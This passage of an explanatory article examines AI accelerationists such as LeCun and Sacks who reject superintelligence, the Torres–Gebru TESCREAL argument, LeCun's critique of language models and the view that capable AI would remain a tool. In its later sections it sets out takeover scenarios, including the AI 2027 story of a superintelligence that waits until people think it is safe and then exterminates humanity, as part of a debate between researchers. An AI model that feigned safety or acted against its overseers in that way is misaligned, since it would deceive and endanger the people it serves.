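# AI accelerationists who reject the idea of superintelligence

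## The claim that accelerationists and AI safety advocates share one worldview

Public arguments about how fast to build artificial intelligence are usually between two camps. Accelerationists, whatever they expect AI to become, want companies to develop it as fast as possible and with little restraint. AI safety advocates ("doomers", to opponents) hold that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe and want research or rules to prevent one. Since 2023 the philosopher Émile P. Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru have argued that the two camps are wings of a single ideology (the shared-worldview claim). On their account, members of both look forward to machines far more intelligent than people, and disagree mainly about how likely those machines are to kill everyone.

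Two prominent supporters of fast AI development do not seem to look forward to superintelligence. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist and now at AMI, argued at a 2026 summit in New Delhi that AI remains far from human-level intelligence and is a tool to amplify people, according to French Tech Journal's *Yann LeCun Pushes Back on AGI Hype at India AI Summit*. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises President Trump on AI, said of the fear that AI could harm people, "I think this is becoming a panic", in CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (September 2026). Sacks belongs to the tech right, the technology investors and officials allied with the Trump administration who favour rapid AI development and light regulation. Basu (2026), in *The All-In-ification of Trump's AI agenda*, describes the president's policy as an "accelerationist AI doctrine".

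LeCun and Sacks each hold a version of the tool view, the belief that AI will have no goals of its own and will stay under human control, no matter how capable it is. Whether they count against the claim of a shared worldview depends on exactly what Torres and Gebru assert, and about whom.

### The terms of the dispute

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, roughly, AI that matches people across nearly all intellectual work, and superintelligence is AI that far exceeds them across nearly all such work. In an intelligence explosion, AI improves AI, and each gain makes the next come faster. In a takeover, AI systems gain lasting control over people against their will.

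AGI is the least clearly defined of these terms. Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race* sets out several competing definitions. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as autonomous systems that outperform humans at "most economically valuable work". Peter Voss, who claims to have helped coin the term, defines it as a computer that matches or exceeds the cognitive abilities of a smart, well-educated person. Cassio Pennachin and Ben Goertzel, who popularised the term, wanted a program with its own thoughts, worries and feelings.

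Gebru and Torres use "AGI" in a stronger sense than OpenAI or Voss. In the abstract of their joint paper, which the Center for Genetics and Society reprints, they call AGI "an imagined system with more intelligence than anything we have ever seen", which is close to superintelligence. Someone who expects machines to do most paid work within a few years is predicting AGI by OpenAI's definition, but may still think superintelligence is a fantasy.

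### An inch apart on the map

Torres made the claim most directly in December 2023, in the Truthdig article *‘Effective Accelerationism’ and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia*. A fight at OpenAI prompted the article. The company's board had just dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, who returned within a week. Journalists presented the affair as a clash between accelerationists and effective altruists. Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to do the most good, and many of its members work on AI risk.

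Torres asked readers to picture a map of ideologies five feet square. Accelerationism and EA would be about an inch apart, and from five steps back they would appear to occupy the same spot. AI ethics, the field that studies harms AI already causes, such as worker exploitation, biased algorithms and disinformation, would be about three feet from both. The distances reflect Torres's judgement of how much the ideas overlap, not a survey or count of beliefs.

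Torres's comparison is also narrower than the labels "accelerationism" and "EA" suggest, because it is mostly between effective accelerationism and longtermism. Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is an online movement led by Guillaume Verdon (who posts as "Beff Jezos") that treats faster technological growth as a goal in itself. Torres cites two of its supporters, mainly Verdon but also the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who put "e/acc" in his Twitter profile. Longtermism is the view that making the very distant future go well is a key moral priority of the present, or the overriding one. Torres says "longtermism" would be a more accurate label than "EA", since many effective altruists care about global poverty or farm animals and have little interest in AGI. The essay does not mention LeCun or Sacks.

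Torres grants that the differences between the two camps are "not trivial". The largest is over how dangerous AI is. Verdon puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AGI at "zero or near zero", and Andreessen has written that AI "will not destroy the world", while many longtermists fear that a badly designed AGI would kill everyone by default. This is largely why the camps also disagree about government regulation. Longtermists believe that safety research lags behind capabilities research, so they want the state to hold back capabilities research until safety research catches up. Accelerationists think such rules would delay a great deal of good without preventing any harm. Most are also libertarians, and so inclined to oppose regulation anyway. They say the best protection against a dangerous AGI would be a thousand good ones, so they want developers to release advanced systems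 openly.

The two camps also differ in their ultimate aims, though Torres thinks this matters little in practice. Verdon wants civilisation to climb the Kardashev scale, which ranks civilisations by whether they can use the energy of a planet, a star or a galaxy. Longtermists want to maximise moral value, which Torres describes as the total amount of pleasurable experience in the universe. They hope to increase it by creating enormous numbers of future people, many of them digital minds living in computer simulations. Torres suggests that consuming as much energy as possible "might be the best way" to produce the value that longtermists seek.

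Most of the essay then describes resemblances between the two camps. William MacAskill, a founder of EA, argues that if future people are well enough off, a civilisation twice as large is twice as good, while Verdon and his colleagues call for population growth and interstellar transport. Writers in both camps fear technological stagnation. Toby Ord, another founder of EA, has proposed an additional level on the Kardashev scale for a civilisation that harnesses the energy of the entire universe. Neither side insists that the inhabitants of this future be biological, so long as they are conscious.

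Further evidence comes from how AI safety advocates describe themselves. When someone on Twitter asked whether there was a version of e/acc for everything except nuclear weapons, bioweapons, AI-enabled warfare and authoritarian surveillance, Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute replied that the existing term was "doomer". Emmett Shear, who briefly replaced Altman at OpenAI, called himself "basically e/acc on literally everything" except the attempt to build human-level AI. Bensinger's institute began, under Eliezer Yudkowsky, with the stated mission of accelerating towards artificial intelligence. Torres concludes that the quarrel is a "family dispute", and adds that such disputes can be vicious. Gebru's research institute, DAIR, endorses this conclusion in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, which quotes Torres's line that the two visions of the future are "more or less identical".

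### The TESCREAL argument

TESCREAL is Torres and Gebru's acronym for seven linked ideologies that, they argue, drive the race to AGI. Torres introduced it to general readers in 2023, in Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*. Gebru and Torres published the full argument in 2024 as "The TESCREAL Bundle" in the journal *First Monday*. The letters stand for the following, roughly in order of appearance.

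| Ideology | Central idea | Associated figures |
|---|---|---|
| Transhumanism | People should use technology to re-engineer themselves, eventually into a "posthuman" species | Julian Huxley, Nick Bostrom |
| Extropianism | Intelligence and lifespan can expand without limit, and free markets should lead the way | Max More |
| Singularitarianism | Accelerating technology, perhaps through self-improving AI, will bring a rupture in history called the Singularity | Ray Kurzweil |
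| Cosmism | Posthumans should spread through space and redesign the universe itself | Ben Goertzel |
| Rationalism | People can train themselves to reason better, and should apply that reasoning to AI above all | Eliezer Yudkowsky |
| Effective altruism | Evidence and calculation should decide how to do the most good | William MacAskill, Toby Ord |
| Longtermism | The far future could hold so many people that shaping it outweighs most present concerns | Nick Bostrom, Hilary Greaves |

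Longtermism is the main link between the older ideas and present-day AI policy, and Torres reconstructs its reasoning as follows. Effective altruists want to benefit as many people as they can. If humanity spreads through space, nearly everyone who could ever live will live in the far future. Bostrom, a philosopher, has estimated that the accessible universe could support 10^58 digital people, compared with the 1.3 billion people now in multidimensional poverty. Ensuring that those future people come to exist therefore matters most. A well-designed AGI would make their existence far more likely, but a badly designed one would prevent it. Torres says this is why longtermists created the field of AI safety and why they also want somebody to build AGI eventually.

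*The TESCREAL Bundle* (Jaiswal, 2025) summarises four reasons Gebru and Torres give for grouping the ideologies together. First, the ideologies descend from transhumanism, which twentieth-century eugenicists developed, and their present-day communities overlap. Second, their followers share an eschatology, or doctrine about humanity's ultimate fate, with a paradise and an apocalypse that Gebru and Torres call "two sides of the same coin". Third, discriminatory attitudes, including a preoccupation with IQ, recur across the communities. Fourth, their members have great wealth and influence. Only the second reason concerns beliefs about what AI will do, so a person could accept everything Gebru and Torres write about ancestry and money and still doubt that accelerationists and safety advocates now expect the same future.

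Funding has crossed between the two camps. Globaia lists sums from the *First Monday* paper: more than $1.6 million from the investor Peter Thiel to Yudkowsky's institute, early funding for the AI company DeepMind from Thiel, Elon Musk and the safety-minded investor Jaan Tallinn, and $30 million for OpenAI from Open Philanthropy, an EA funder. Anthropic raised $704 million within a year of its founding, $500 million of it from the companies of Sam Bankman-Fried, then a leading effective altruist. In an interview with Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, Torres concluded from this history that, had these ideologies never existed, AGI would almost certainly not be a subject of discussion today. Torres said the profit motive is half of the explanation for the AI companies, or perhaps less.

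It is harder to say how many people the claim covers. In the 2023 article on the acronym, Torres defines a "TESCREAList" as someone who endorses most or all of the bundle, and later in it as anyone "linked to more than one" of the ideologies. The second test is much easier to meet. Andreessen meets both, since he described himself on Twitter as a TESCREAList for a time. Jaiswal reports that the *First Monday* paper also names Musk, Thiel, Altman and several other very rich men as adherents of the ideologies or of their utopian vision. But Gebru and Torres write in the same paper that not everyone who works towards AGI holds these views.

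Two remarks are relevant to LeCun, though neither mentions him. In a 2023 public discussion, published as Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, Gebru said that the researchers who had spent decades on deep learning, the method behind today's AI, were not necessarily part of the bundle. She gave Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio as examples, and described a later "merger" between that group and the TESCREAL companies. LeCun belongs to the same generation of researchers. Torres told Midlane (2025, *The Curious Sci-Fi Beliefs of the AI Tech Elite*) that all the major AI companies had emerged from the movement "with maybe the exception of Meta", where LeCun was then chief AI scientist. Torres qualified the exception by adding that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, is a transhumanist.

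Critics such as Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, question whether the label explains anything at all.

### Five premises

Neither Torres nor Gebru sets out the supposed common creed as a numbered list. Taken apart, it comes to five beliefs:

- Arrival: AI will soon exceed people across nearly all intellectual work, by roughly today's methods.
- Explosion: AI will then speed up its own improvement, so that a modest lead over people quickly becomes a vast one.
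- Independence: such AI may pursue goals of its own and take control from people.
- Single winner: whoever builds such AI first, whether a company, a state or the AI itself, will dominate everyone else.
- Cosmic future: the proper aim of all this is a vast civilisation beyond Earth.

The premises support one another, but someone can accept some and reject others. An intelligence explosion would make a single winner more likely, because a lead of a few months could become insurmountable. It would not necessarily make AI independent, since a very capable system might still do what its owner asked, and the owner would then be the winner. Someone might also expect machines to overtake people within a few years without ever thinking about other galaxies.

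Torres explicitly attributes the vision of a cosmic future to both camps by name, and does so more often and more firmly than for anything else on the list. This shared vision is what makes the two camps so close. In the 2023 discussion, Torres said that both imagine people becoming digital, colonising space and living forever, and that they differ mainly in how probable they think it is that AGI will kill everybody.

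Torres's account only partly includes the premise that superintelligence will arrive soon and by roughly today's methods. Torres writes that superintelligent AGI is the most straightforward route to utopia and, in a later encyclopedia entry, *TESCREAL*, that utopia is probably impossible without AGI. Both statements make AGI necessary to the plan, but neither says it is close. Torres does write that "many longtermists" believe AGI is close, and this belief is easy to find among people who worry about AI. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, from the research institute Forethought, opens with "a serious chance" of AI far smarter than humans within a decade. On method, Torres says only that members of the movement see today's language models as stepping stones to AGI. LeCun dislikes the term AGI but has said, as quoted in *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety*, that machines will "eventually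 surpass human intelligence in all domains where humans are intelligent". He can believe this and still reject the premise's claims about timing and method.

Torres describes belief in an intelligence explosion as singularitarian. On this view, a sufficiently intelligent AI system begins to improve itself and very quickly surpasses people as far as people surpass cockroaches. Elsewhere, Torres writes that the Singularity is "perhaps" driven by such a process. The link to accelerationists is weaker. Torres points to the "technocapital singularity" of e/acc, but Verdon's movement defines that as a limit in the extraction and use of energy, not as software that rewrites itself.

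The evidence that both camps believe AGI would be independent has to be indirect, because Torres presents the danger of a takeover as their main disagreement. Longtermists fear an AGI that turns on its creators, and accelerationists call the fear unscientific. The two could still share the weaker assumption that AGI would be capable of acting against people, however unlikely it is to do so. Torres's account of the accelerationists implies that they accept this, since their plan to hold a dangerous AGI in check with a thousand good ones makes sense only if an AGI can be dangerous. The tool view rules out even this assumption, at least where the danger is supposed to come from the AI's own goals rather than from its users.

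The premise of a single winner has the least direct support in these writings. Torres implies something like it when describing the longtermists' race between safety and capabilities, in which the first AGI either opens the way to utopia or kills everyone. Gebru comes close to it when she says that Musk predicts an apocalypse whenever he cannot control the leading company. But the accelerationists in Torres's essay hope for a free market with many competing AGIs and none in charge.

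## LeCun's case that language models will not become superintelligent

LeCun rejects both the claim that AI will soon surpass people and the claim that it will do so by roughly today's methods. Those methods centre on large language models (LLMs), which learn by predicting text and power chatbots such as ChatGPT. In a 2025 interview on the Big Technology Podcast, he said there was "absolutely no way" to reach human-level AI just by scaling up LLMs (training bigger ones on more data).

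In *Learning Abstractions* (2026), a conversation with the Google executive Manyika, LeCun said there was "no question" that machines would one day be as intelligent as humans "in all domains, including science". French Tech Journal reported that in New Delhi he expected machines to surpass people in every domain, "maybe in the lifetime of some people here, possibly not in mine".

### One token at a time

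An LLM writes in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The network processes all the text so far and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The program picks one at random, weighted by those probabilities, adds it to the end of the text, and repeats the process with the longer text. Engineers call this autoregressive generation, because each output becomes part of the next input. In a March 2024 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, LeCun said that LLMs "spit out one token after the other without planning the answer".

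His best-known argument against LLMs starts from this cycle. He made it in a series of Twitter posts, which the Japanese wiki page *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る* ("An autoregressive LLM always errs") reproduces. Let e be the probability that any one token "exits the tree of 'correct' answers". The tree contains every correct answer and branches where they diverge, so a token that leaves it makes the answer wrong. If e is the same for every token and errors are independent, an answer of n tokens is right with probability (1 − e)^n, which falls towards zero as n grows.

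| Error rate per token (e) | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 0.004% | practically 0 |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

A thousand tokens is about 750 English words, so a model with a 1% error rate per token would almost never get through two pages without going wrong. Better training lowers the error rate, but cutting it to a tenth only allows answers ten times as long with the same chance of being correct. LeCun concluded in his posts that training can reduce but not remove the problem, and that solving it would require LLMs that are not autoregressive.

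He has kept to the argument since. He told Fridman that independence was "a very strong assumption". By September 2025, his slides for a seminar at New York University called the problem "not fixable (without a major redesign)", as quoted in PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto-regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026), which LeCun co-wrote, repeats that the errors of such models "diverge exponentially with prediction length".

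### Where the formula breaks

The algebra is sound, but whether it describes a real model depends on three assumptions. Miranda (2026) lists them in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*: the error rate is the same at every position, errors are independent, and the model never recovers from an error.

LeCun noted that his argument assumes errors are independent, but this assumption matters less than it seems. If each new token carries at least some fixed risk of ruining the answer, however well it has gone so far, the chance of a correct answer shrinks exponentially with length even if the errors are related. The conclusion fails only if the risk falls as the answer grows, or if the model can repair its mistakes.

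Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, argue that the risk does fall for most tokens, because once a sentence is under way, grammar and the preceding text largely determine what comes next. In the studies they draw on, only about 5% to 10% of tokens depend on distant context, such as factual claims or logical connectives. They give these key tokens a separate error rate, so the formula becomes (1 − e_key)^k × (1 − e_non)^(n − k), where k is the number of key tokens and e_non, the error rate for all the others, is close to zero. If an answer of 1,000 tokens has 90 key tokens with a 1% risk each, and the risk from the others is ignored, it will be right about 40% of the time, compared with 0.004% under LeCun's formula with a 1% risk for every token.

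That is a large improvement, but the decline is still exponential if key tokens make up a fixed share of the text. Arbuzov and colleagues therefore hypothesize that the number of key tokens, k, grows more slowly than the answer's length, or stops growing, because even a book-length argument depends on a limited number of decisions. They concede that nobody has yet measured k and both error rates together on one benchmark.

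A stronger objection to LeCun's formula is that models can recover from mistakes. A model cannot delete a token, but it can write that the last step was wrong and redo it. Miranda suggests treating this as a chain with two states, on track and off track, with some chance at each token of getting back on track. If the chance of going off track is 1% per token and the chance of returning is 5%, the probability of being on track levels off at about 83%, however long the answer gets. Miranda offers this chain as a hypothesis to test against success rates at different answer lengths.

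LeCun could answer that a mistake the model later corrects never left the tree of correct answers. The formula would then still hold, but it would lose most of its predictive force, because e would count only the mistakes the model can't recover from rather than all the mistakes an observer can see. Nothing in the argument shows that unrecoverable mistakes are common.

Mistakes can also lead to more mistakes, because a model reads its own errors as it continues writing. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) describes how every later token builds on the corrupted text. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) gives a rough model in which past errors add to the risk of new ones, so that the failure rate climbs by a constant factor at each step. This factor is assumed and has not been measured. But any such contamination would make it harder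 for a language model to recover unaided, and would make outside checks more valuable.

Such checks greatly reduce the number of tokens a model needs to generate to reach a correct answer. Suppose a model with a 1% error rate per token must write a 1,000-token proof, and a program can tell valid reasoning from invalid. If the program checks only finished proofs, the model needs about 23,000 attempts on average, or 23 million tokens. If the program can check the proof in ten steps of 100 tokens, each step takes fewer than three attempts on average, and the whole proof takes about 2,700 tokens. Proof checkers such as Lean do this for mathematics, and automated tests do something similar for software. LeCun acknowledged to Manyika that if the outputs are programs or proofs, "you can run and check them", and the system can then rate its own work.

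Current models also provide a more direct test of LeCun's formula, because they can write out long stretches of reasoning before answering. If the formula described them, each extra token would make the answer less reliable. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) found that extra reasoning improved results, by far more on text and symbolic tasks than on images. This also weakens another complaint LeCun made to Fridman, that an LLM uses the same amount of computation on every token, however hard the question. A model can use more computation on a hard question by writing more tokens.

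### World models and AMI Labs

LeCun's second argument does not depend on LLMs making errors. He told Fridman that intelligent behaviour requires an understanding of the physical world, persistent memory, reasoning and planning, and that LLMs have none of these except in very primitive form. He attributes much of the problem to their training on text. Babies learn that unsupported objects fall, for example, but people rarely write this down because everyone already knows it.

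He supports this by counting bytes. In 2024 he estimated that a four-year-old has been awake for 16,000 hours and has taken in about 10^15 bytes through the eyes, about fifty times the size of an LLM's training text. His September 2025 slides give 1.1 × 10^14 bytes for the child and 0.9 × 10^14 for the LLM, so his own later figures nearly eliminate the gap. Fridman raised another objection, that language is already compressed and may hold much more knowledge per byte than vision does. LeCun's own research also suggests this, since it starts from the observation that much of the detail in a video is useless for prediction.

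LeCun favors systems with a world model over LLMs. In a lecture at Brown, he defined a world model as one that takes the current state of the world and an action the system might take, and predicts the state that would follow (Brown University, *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI*, 2026).

LeCun says he and his colleagues at Meta spent about ten years trying to build one by training networks to predict the next frames of a video, much as an LLM predicts the next token, and failed. An LLM can give every token a probability because its vocabulary is finite, but nobody knows how to do the same for all possible video frames. Much of what the frames show is also unpredictable. When a camera pans across a room, a model may predict that a wall is coming, but it cannot predict what painting hangs there or what the carpet looks like.

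LeCun's solution is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, which predicts an abstract summary of a scene instead of its pixels. During training, a network called the encoder turns an image or video into a list of numbers, its representation, and does the same for a damaged copy. A second network, the predictor, then predicts the original's representation from the copy's. Because the two networks learn together, the encoder can drop details that the predictor could never get right. But if the encoder gave every input the same representation, the predictor would always be right and would have learned nothing. LeCun calls this failure "collapse" and says that preventing it is the difficult part. He compares the method to the ideal gas law, which relates the pressure of a gas to its temperature and volume without tracking individual molecules.

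A system with a good world model could plan. It would search through possible sequences of actions, predict where each one leads, and carry out the one that ends nearest its goal, even in situations that nobody had trained it for. For a long task, such as getting from New York to Paris, it would plan at several levels, from choosing a means of transport down to avoiding obstacles. LeCun accepts that some newer systems also search, by having an LLM write many candidate answers and a second network pick the best. He calls this search "very primitive" because it works on strings of tokens rather than representations, and says that such systems are "no longer pure LLMs".

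Meta used the method in V-JEPA 2, from June 2025. According to the abstract, which Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* reprints, researchers trained the model on more than a million hours of internet video and then on less than 62 hours of robot video. It could then direct robot arms in two laboratories to pick up objects and put them down, guided by a picture of the desired result, although the researchers had collected no data from those robots. This is a striking result for so little robot data, but the task is much simpler than clearing a dinner table, which LeCun says a ten-year-old can learn in one go. To get V-JEPA 2 to answer questions about videos, the researchers connected it to a large language model.

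LeCun left Meta in late 2025 to pursue this approach at his own company, AMI Labs (short for Advanced Machine Intelligence). Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) puts the company's funding at $1.03 billion. Dina's *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (2026) describes its product as a different kind of AI, meant to understand the physical world as a child or an animal does. Investors have therefore funded a serious test of the idea, but it has only begun.

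### Why LeCun rejects the term AGI

LeCun calls the term AGI a "misnomer" because human intelligence, the usual model for it, is itself specialised. He objects to the word "general" and is not denying that such machines are possible.

Goldfeder and colleagues support the case with an example from chess. Many regard Magnus Carlsen as the greatest player in history, but he is good at chess only compared with other people, since a computer program can beat him easily. Evolution made humans good at what kept their ancestors alive, and their intelligence feels general to them because they do not notice the tasks they cannot do. Goldfeder and colleagues argue that no machine could be fully general either, citing the "no free lunch" theorem of machine learning, which shows that no single method works best on every possible problem.

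Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, disputed LeCun's view in December 2025, and Elon Musk agreed with Hassabis. They said LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. A brain is general, in their view, because it could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that real brains have limited amounts of all three, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. Unlike Hassabis, LeCun judges a mind's generality by what it can learn within these limits.

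The paper proposes Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence as a replacement for AGI. Such a system could adapt "to exceed humans at any task humans can do" and could also learn useful tasks that people cannot do. It would be judged by how fast it learns new skills. This goal is more ambitious than most definitions of AGI, and a machine that reached it and put its skills to use would be superintelligent. LeCun told Manyika that he prefers the phrase "artificial super intelligence" because using it requires no assumption about how general human intelligence is. His objection to the word AGI is therefore no reason to doubt the arrival premise.

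Goldfeder and colleagues think the AI that folds proteins should be a different system from the one that folds laundry. They point to AlphaFold, which made dramatic gains in predicting protein structures by focusing on that task alone. If this pattern holds, the future will contain many expert systems and no single mind that is better at everything. But the paper also allows that a broad model can match the specialists if it develops specialised parts of its own, as models that route each query to a subset of their parameters already do. So even a single model that did nearly everything well would not refute the paper's case for specialisation.

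### LeCun's forecasts at the end of 2026

Some of LeCun's claims are specific enough to compare with what has happened since.

| Date | Forecast | Source | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | In the next few years, systems that plan their answers will look "extremely different" from autoregressive LLMs | Lex Fridman Podcast | Wrong so far |
| 2025 | Just scaling up LLMs will not produce human-level AI | Big Technology Podcast | Open, and hard to score |
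| 2025 | The idea of a "country of genius in a data center" is "complete BS" | Big Technology Podcast | Looks wrong in mathematics, open elsewhere |
| September 2025 | Compounding errors are not fixable without a major redesign | PPC Land | Wrong for proofs and programs |
| April 2026 | At the very best, researchers will be on a good path to human-level AI within five years | Brown University | Due in 2031 |

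Some of the evidence against LeCun's 2024 forecast comes from his own co-authors. Goldfeder and colleagues complain that autoregressive models "have become the dominant architecture" in general-purpose AI. Developers have added search and long written reasoning to these models, but the models still generate text one token at a time.

Mathematics provides the strongest evidence against LeCun's case. Kelly and colleagues' list of recent LLM achievements includes computer-checked progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, and a reported formalisation of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis in Lean. Formal proofs on this scale run to many thousands of tokens, and the checker rejects any proof with a single invalid step. AI agents also now often finish programming jobs that would take a skilled programmer a day or more.

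LeCun has partly allowed for these results. In New Delhi in early 2026, he called LLMs "mostly information retrieval systems" for knowledge that people have already created. He was more careful at a round table in Seoul on 12 October, where he said that current AI only replays humanity's accumulated knowledge, except in mathematics and software development (박, 2026, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*).

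The exception is large. It covers mathematics and software, where programs can check the work and the error argument is weakest. Much of AI research consists of mathematics and software, so the exception also matters for the explosion premise, although LeCun expects AI to advance gradually.

LeCun's claim about "just scaling up LLMs" is hard to judge because leading developers now also train models by trial and error on problems with checkable answers, and let them search. He can treat each success of these systems as proof that pure LLMs were not enough. He may be right about that, but the arrival premise is about roughly today's methods, which include these additions.

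The best evidence in his favour comes from questions that people find easy. Kelly and colleagues at Google wrote 544 short prompts in groups of four, each made up of an original question and three close variants. One prompt shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many at the front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the prompts correctly on a single try. When they had to succeed consistently across repeated tries and variants, their average fell to 85.8%. Faisal (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* that the top model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 92.4%. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers.

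Both results fit LeCun's claims. He told Fridman in 2024 that changing a few words in a question could turn a good answer into nonsense, and the drop in scores when models must succeed consistently rather than once is a milder version of that. He would also expect errors to be concentrated in vision for systems that learn mainly from text. But the exam overstates how often models fail, because Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five earlier models had got it wrong. *HumanSightBench* (2026) is less open to this objection because its 2,876 visual questions had to be easy for people, regardless of how models performed on them. Models still showed consistent weaknesses. Neither benchmark shows that a JEPA system would do better, or that more training on images would fail to close the gap.

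The evidence on everyday reasoning in text now goes against LeCun. SimpleBench has more than 200 multiple-choice questions about space and time, social situations and trick wording. Nine people without specialist knowledge averaged 83.7%. The SimpleBench team used to state on its website that this beat every model, including Claude Fable at 81.9%, but has since crossed the statement out. LeCun told Fridman that most of what babies learn about the physical world is absent from text. Either text contains more of this knowledge than he thought, or models need less of it to answer such questions.

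How far off superintelligence seems depends partly on which abilities count. LeCun wants machines that can handle the physical world at least as well as an animal does, and the systems of 2026 are far from meeting that standard. The arrival premise requires only that AI exceed people across nearly all intellectual work, much of which consists of text, code and mathematics. AI could therefore satisfy the premise without being able to do physical tasks such as clearing a dinner table.

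## The argument that capable machines would remain tools

LeCun expects machines to surpass people eventually, so the limits of today's language models cannot fully explain his confidence that machines will not take over. He also claims that a machine will pursue only the aims people build into it, however intelligent it becomes. If he is right, the independence premise is false even once superintelligence exists.

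### Where the wish to dominate comes from

At a conference near Delhi in February 2026, the journalist Shoma Chaudhury asked LeCun whether a superintelligence built on something other than an LLM might seek world domination. He replied that people expect this because humans are the only intelligent creatures they know. He thinks the human desire to dominate comes from emotion and from life in groups, whose members crave prestige, rather than from intelligence. ThePrint's *Why 'Godfather of AI' Yann LeCun isn't worried about LLMs developing superintelligence* (2026) quotes his conclusion: "Machines will only desire domination if we hardwire it into them." He has made the same argument about apes, saying that chimpanzees live in groups and fight over rank, while orangutans, which are also very clever, mostly live alone and show little interest in ruling one another.

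According to this argument, intelligence is skill at finding the means to a goal, and it does not supply the goal itself. Evolution gave people and chimpanzees their goals, including status, but engineers will choose the goals of machines and have no reason to include a lust for power.

AI safety advocates accept part of this argument. Bostrom's "orthogonality thesis", a standard idea among them, holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. They use it to argue that a very intelligent machine need not be kind, while LeCun uses much the same idea to argue that it need not be ambitious. The two sides disagree about whether engineers can reliably give a machine the goal they intend, and about what a machine might do while pursuing a goal that sounds harmless.

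"Tool" is a slightly misleading word for the world-model systems LeCun wants to build, because they would search for actions that bring about a result somebody has asked for, while a tool like a hammer has no goal. At an Nvidia conference in March 2025, he compared them to employees. "We're going to be their boss," he said, and added that he likes working with people who are smarter than he is. Shibu (2025) reports in *'We're Going to Be Their Boss'* that LeCun expects people to design superintelligence slowly and steadily, so that its only aim is to carry out the tasks they give it.

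The comparison is less reassuring than it sounds because employees have aims of their own, and firms rely on contracts, audits and the threat of dismissal to keep those aims from doing damage. A boss also has to be able to judge the work. Shibu cites a 2023 OpenAI paper that called overseeing AI much smarter than people "a core challenge". LeCun's answer has to be that machines, unlike employees, will have no competing aims, which is the point in dispute.

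### Pinker's version

Steven Pinker, a Harvard psychologist who is sceptical of AI doom but is not an accelerationist, rejects the idea of an AI takeover for similar reasons. *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (Robbins, 2026), a satire in Rand's voice, points out that Pinker and his opponent Scott Alexander agree that AI is dangerous and that governments should regulate it without banning it.

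Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, helped write *AI 2027*, a widely read forecast of how AI might take over. In September 2026 he challenged Pinker to a public debate. Pinker (2026), in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, declined, but stood by his view that "most of the doomer scenarios are preposterous". His first example was the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary machine told to make paperclips that uses human bodies as raw material. Pinker also told Alexander that he shares his commitment to effective altruism, at least in its "original, lower-case" form. Someone can evidently share part of the moral outlook that Torres attributes to the safety camp and still reject its view of machines.

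Pinker has argued against takeover scenarios since his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*. In an earlier passage, excerpted in ArtsJournal's *Afraid The Robots Will Take Over?*, he says such scenarios commit "the fallacy that intelligence implies a will to power", because the two traits merely happen to come together in humans. He adds that a system that pursued paperclips while ignoring every other goal would be "artificially stupid", so no technologically sophisticated society would build it and put it in charge.

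The first point, which is LeCun's, does not answer the scenario that opens Pinker's long November essay on the subject, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026). As Pinker retells it, the superintelligent AI of *AI 2027* waits until people think they have made it safe, helps to cure most diseases and end poverty, and then exterminates humanity because people have become "too much of an impediment". The machine kills people because they are in the way of something else it is doing, which does not require it to enjoy power. Commenters on an online forum made the same complaint years earlier in *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling*. They objected to Pinker's remark about machines developing an "alpha-male lust for domination" and suggested that he had not understood the argument he was attacking.

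Pinker's second point depends on what it means to ignore a goal. A machine that did not know people mind being turned into paperclips would be stupid. But an intelligent machine could know this and give it no weight, just as a skilled burglar knows that householders object to burglary and steals anyway.

He also argues that intelligence is not a single quantity that can grow without limit. In his view, any intelligent system is a mechanism "good at solving some problems but not others" and can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, replies that he needs no theory of intelligence, only the fact that each generation of models is more capable than the last. He adds that skills tend to rise together: the models that translate best also write the best sonnets and forecast politics best, often without special training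 in any of these. If so, a system built for a harmless job may also acquire the planning and persuasion skills needed for a harmful one. This reply gives a reason to doubt that machines will stay specialised, but it does not show what goals they will have, so it does not refute the view that they would remain tools.

### Guardrails and jet engines

LeCun does not rely only on engineers' good sense in choosing goals. He also proposes a way to build limits into the machine. In the design he calls objective-driven AI, a system that plans with a world model gives each possible plan a cost. Part of the cost measures how far the predicted outcome falls short of the task. The rest comes from guardrail objectives, which measure how badly the plan breaks certain limits. In symbols, the system chooses the actions *a* that minimise

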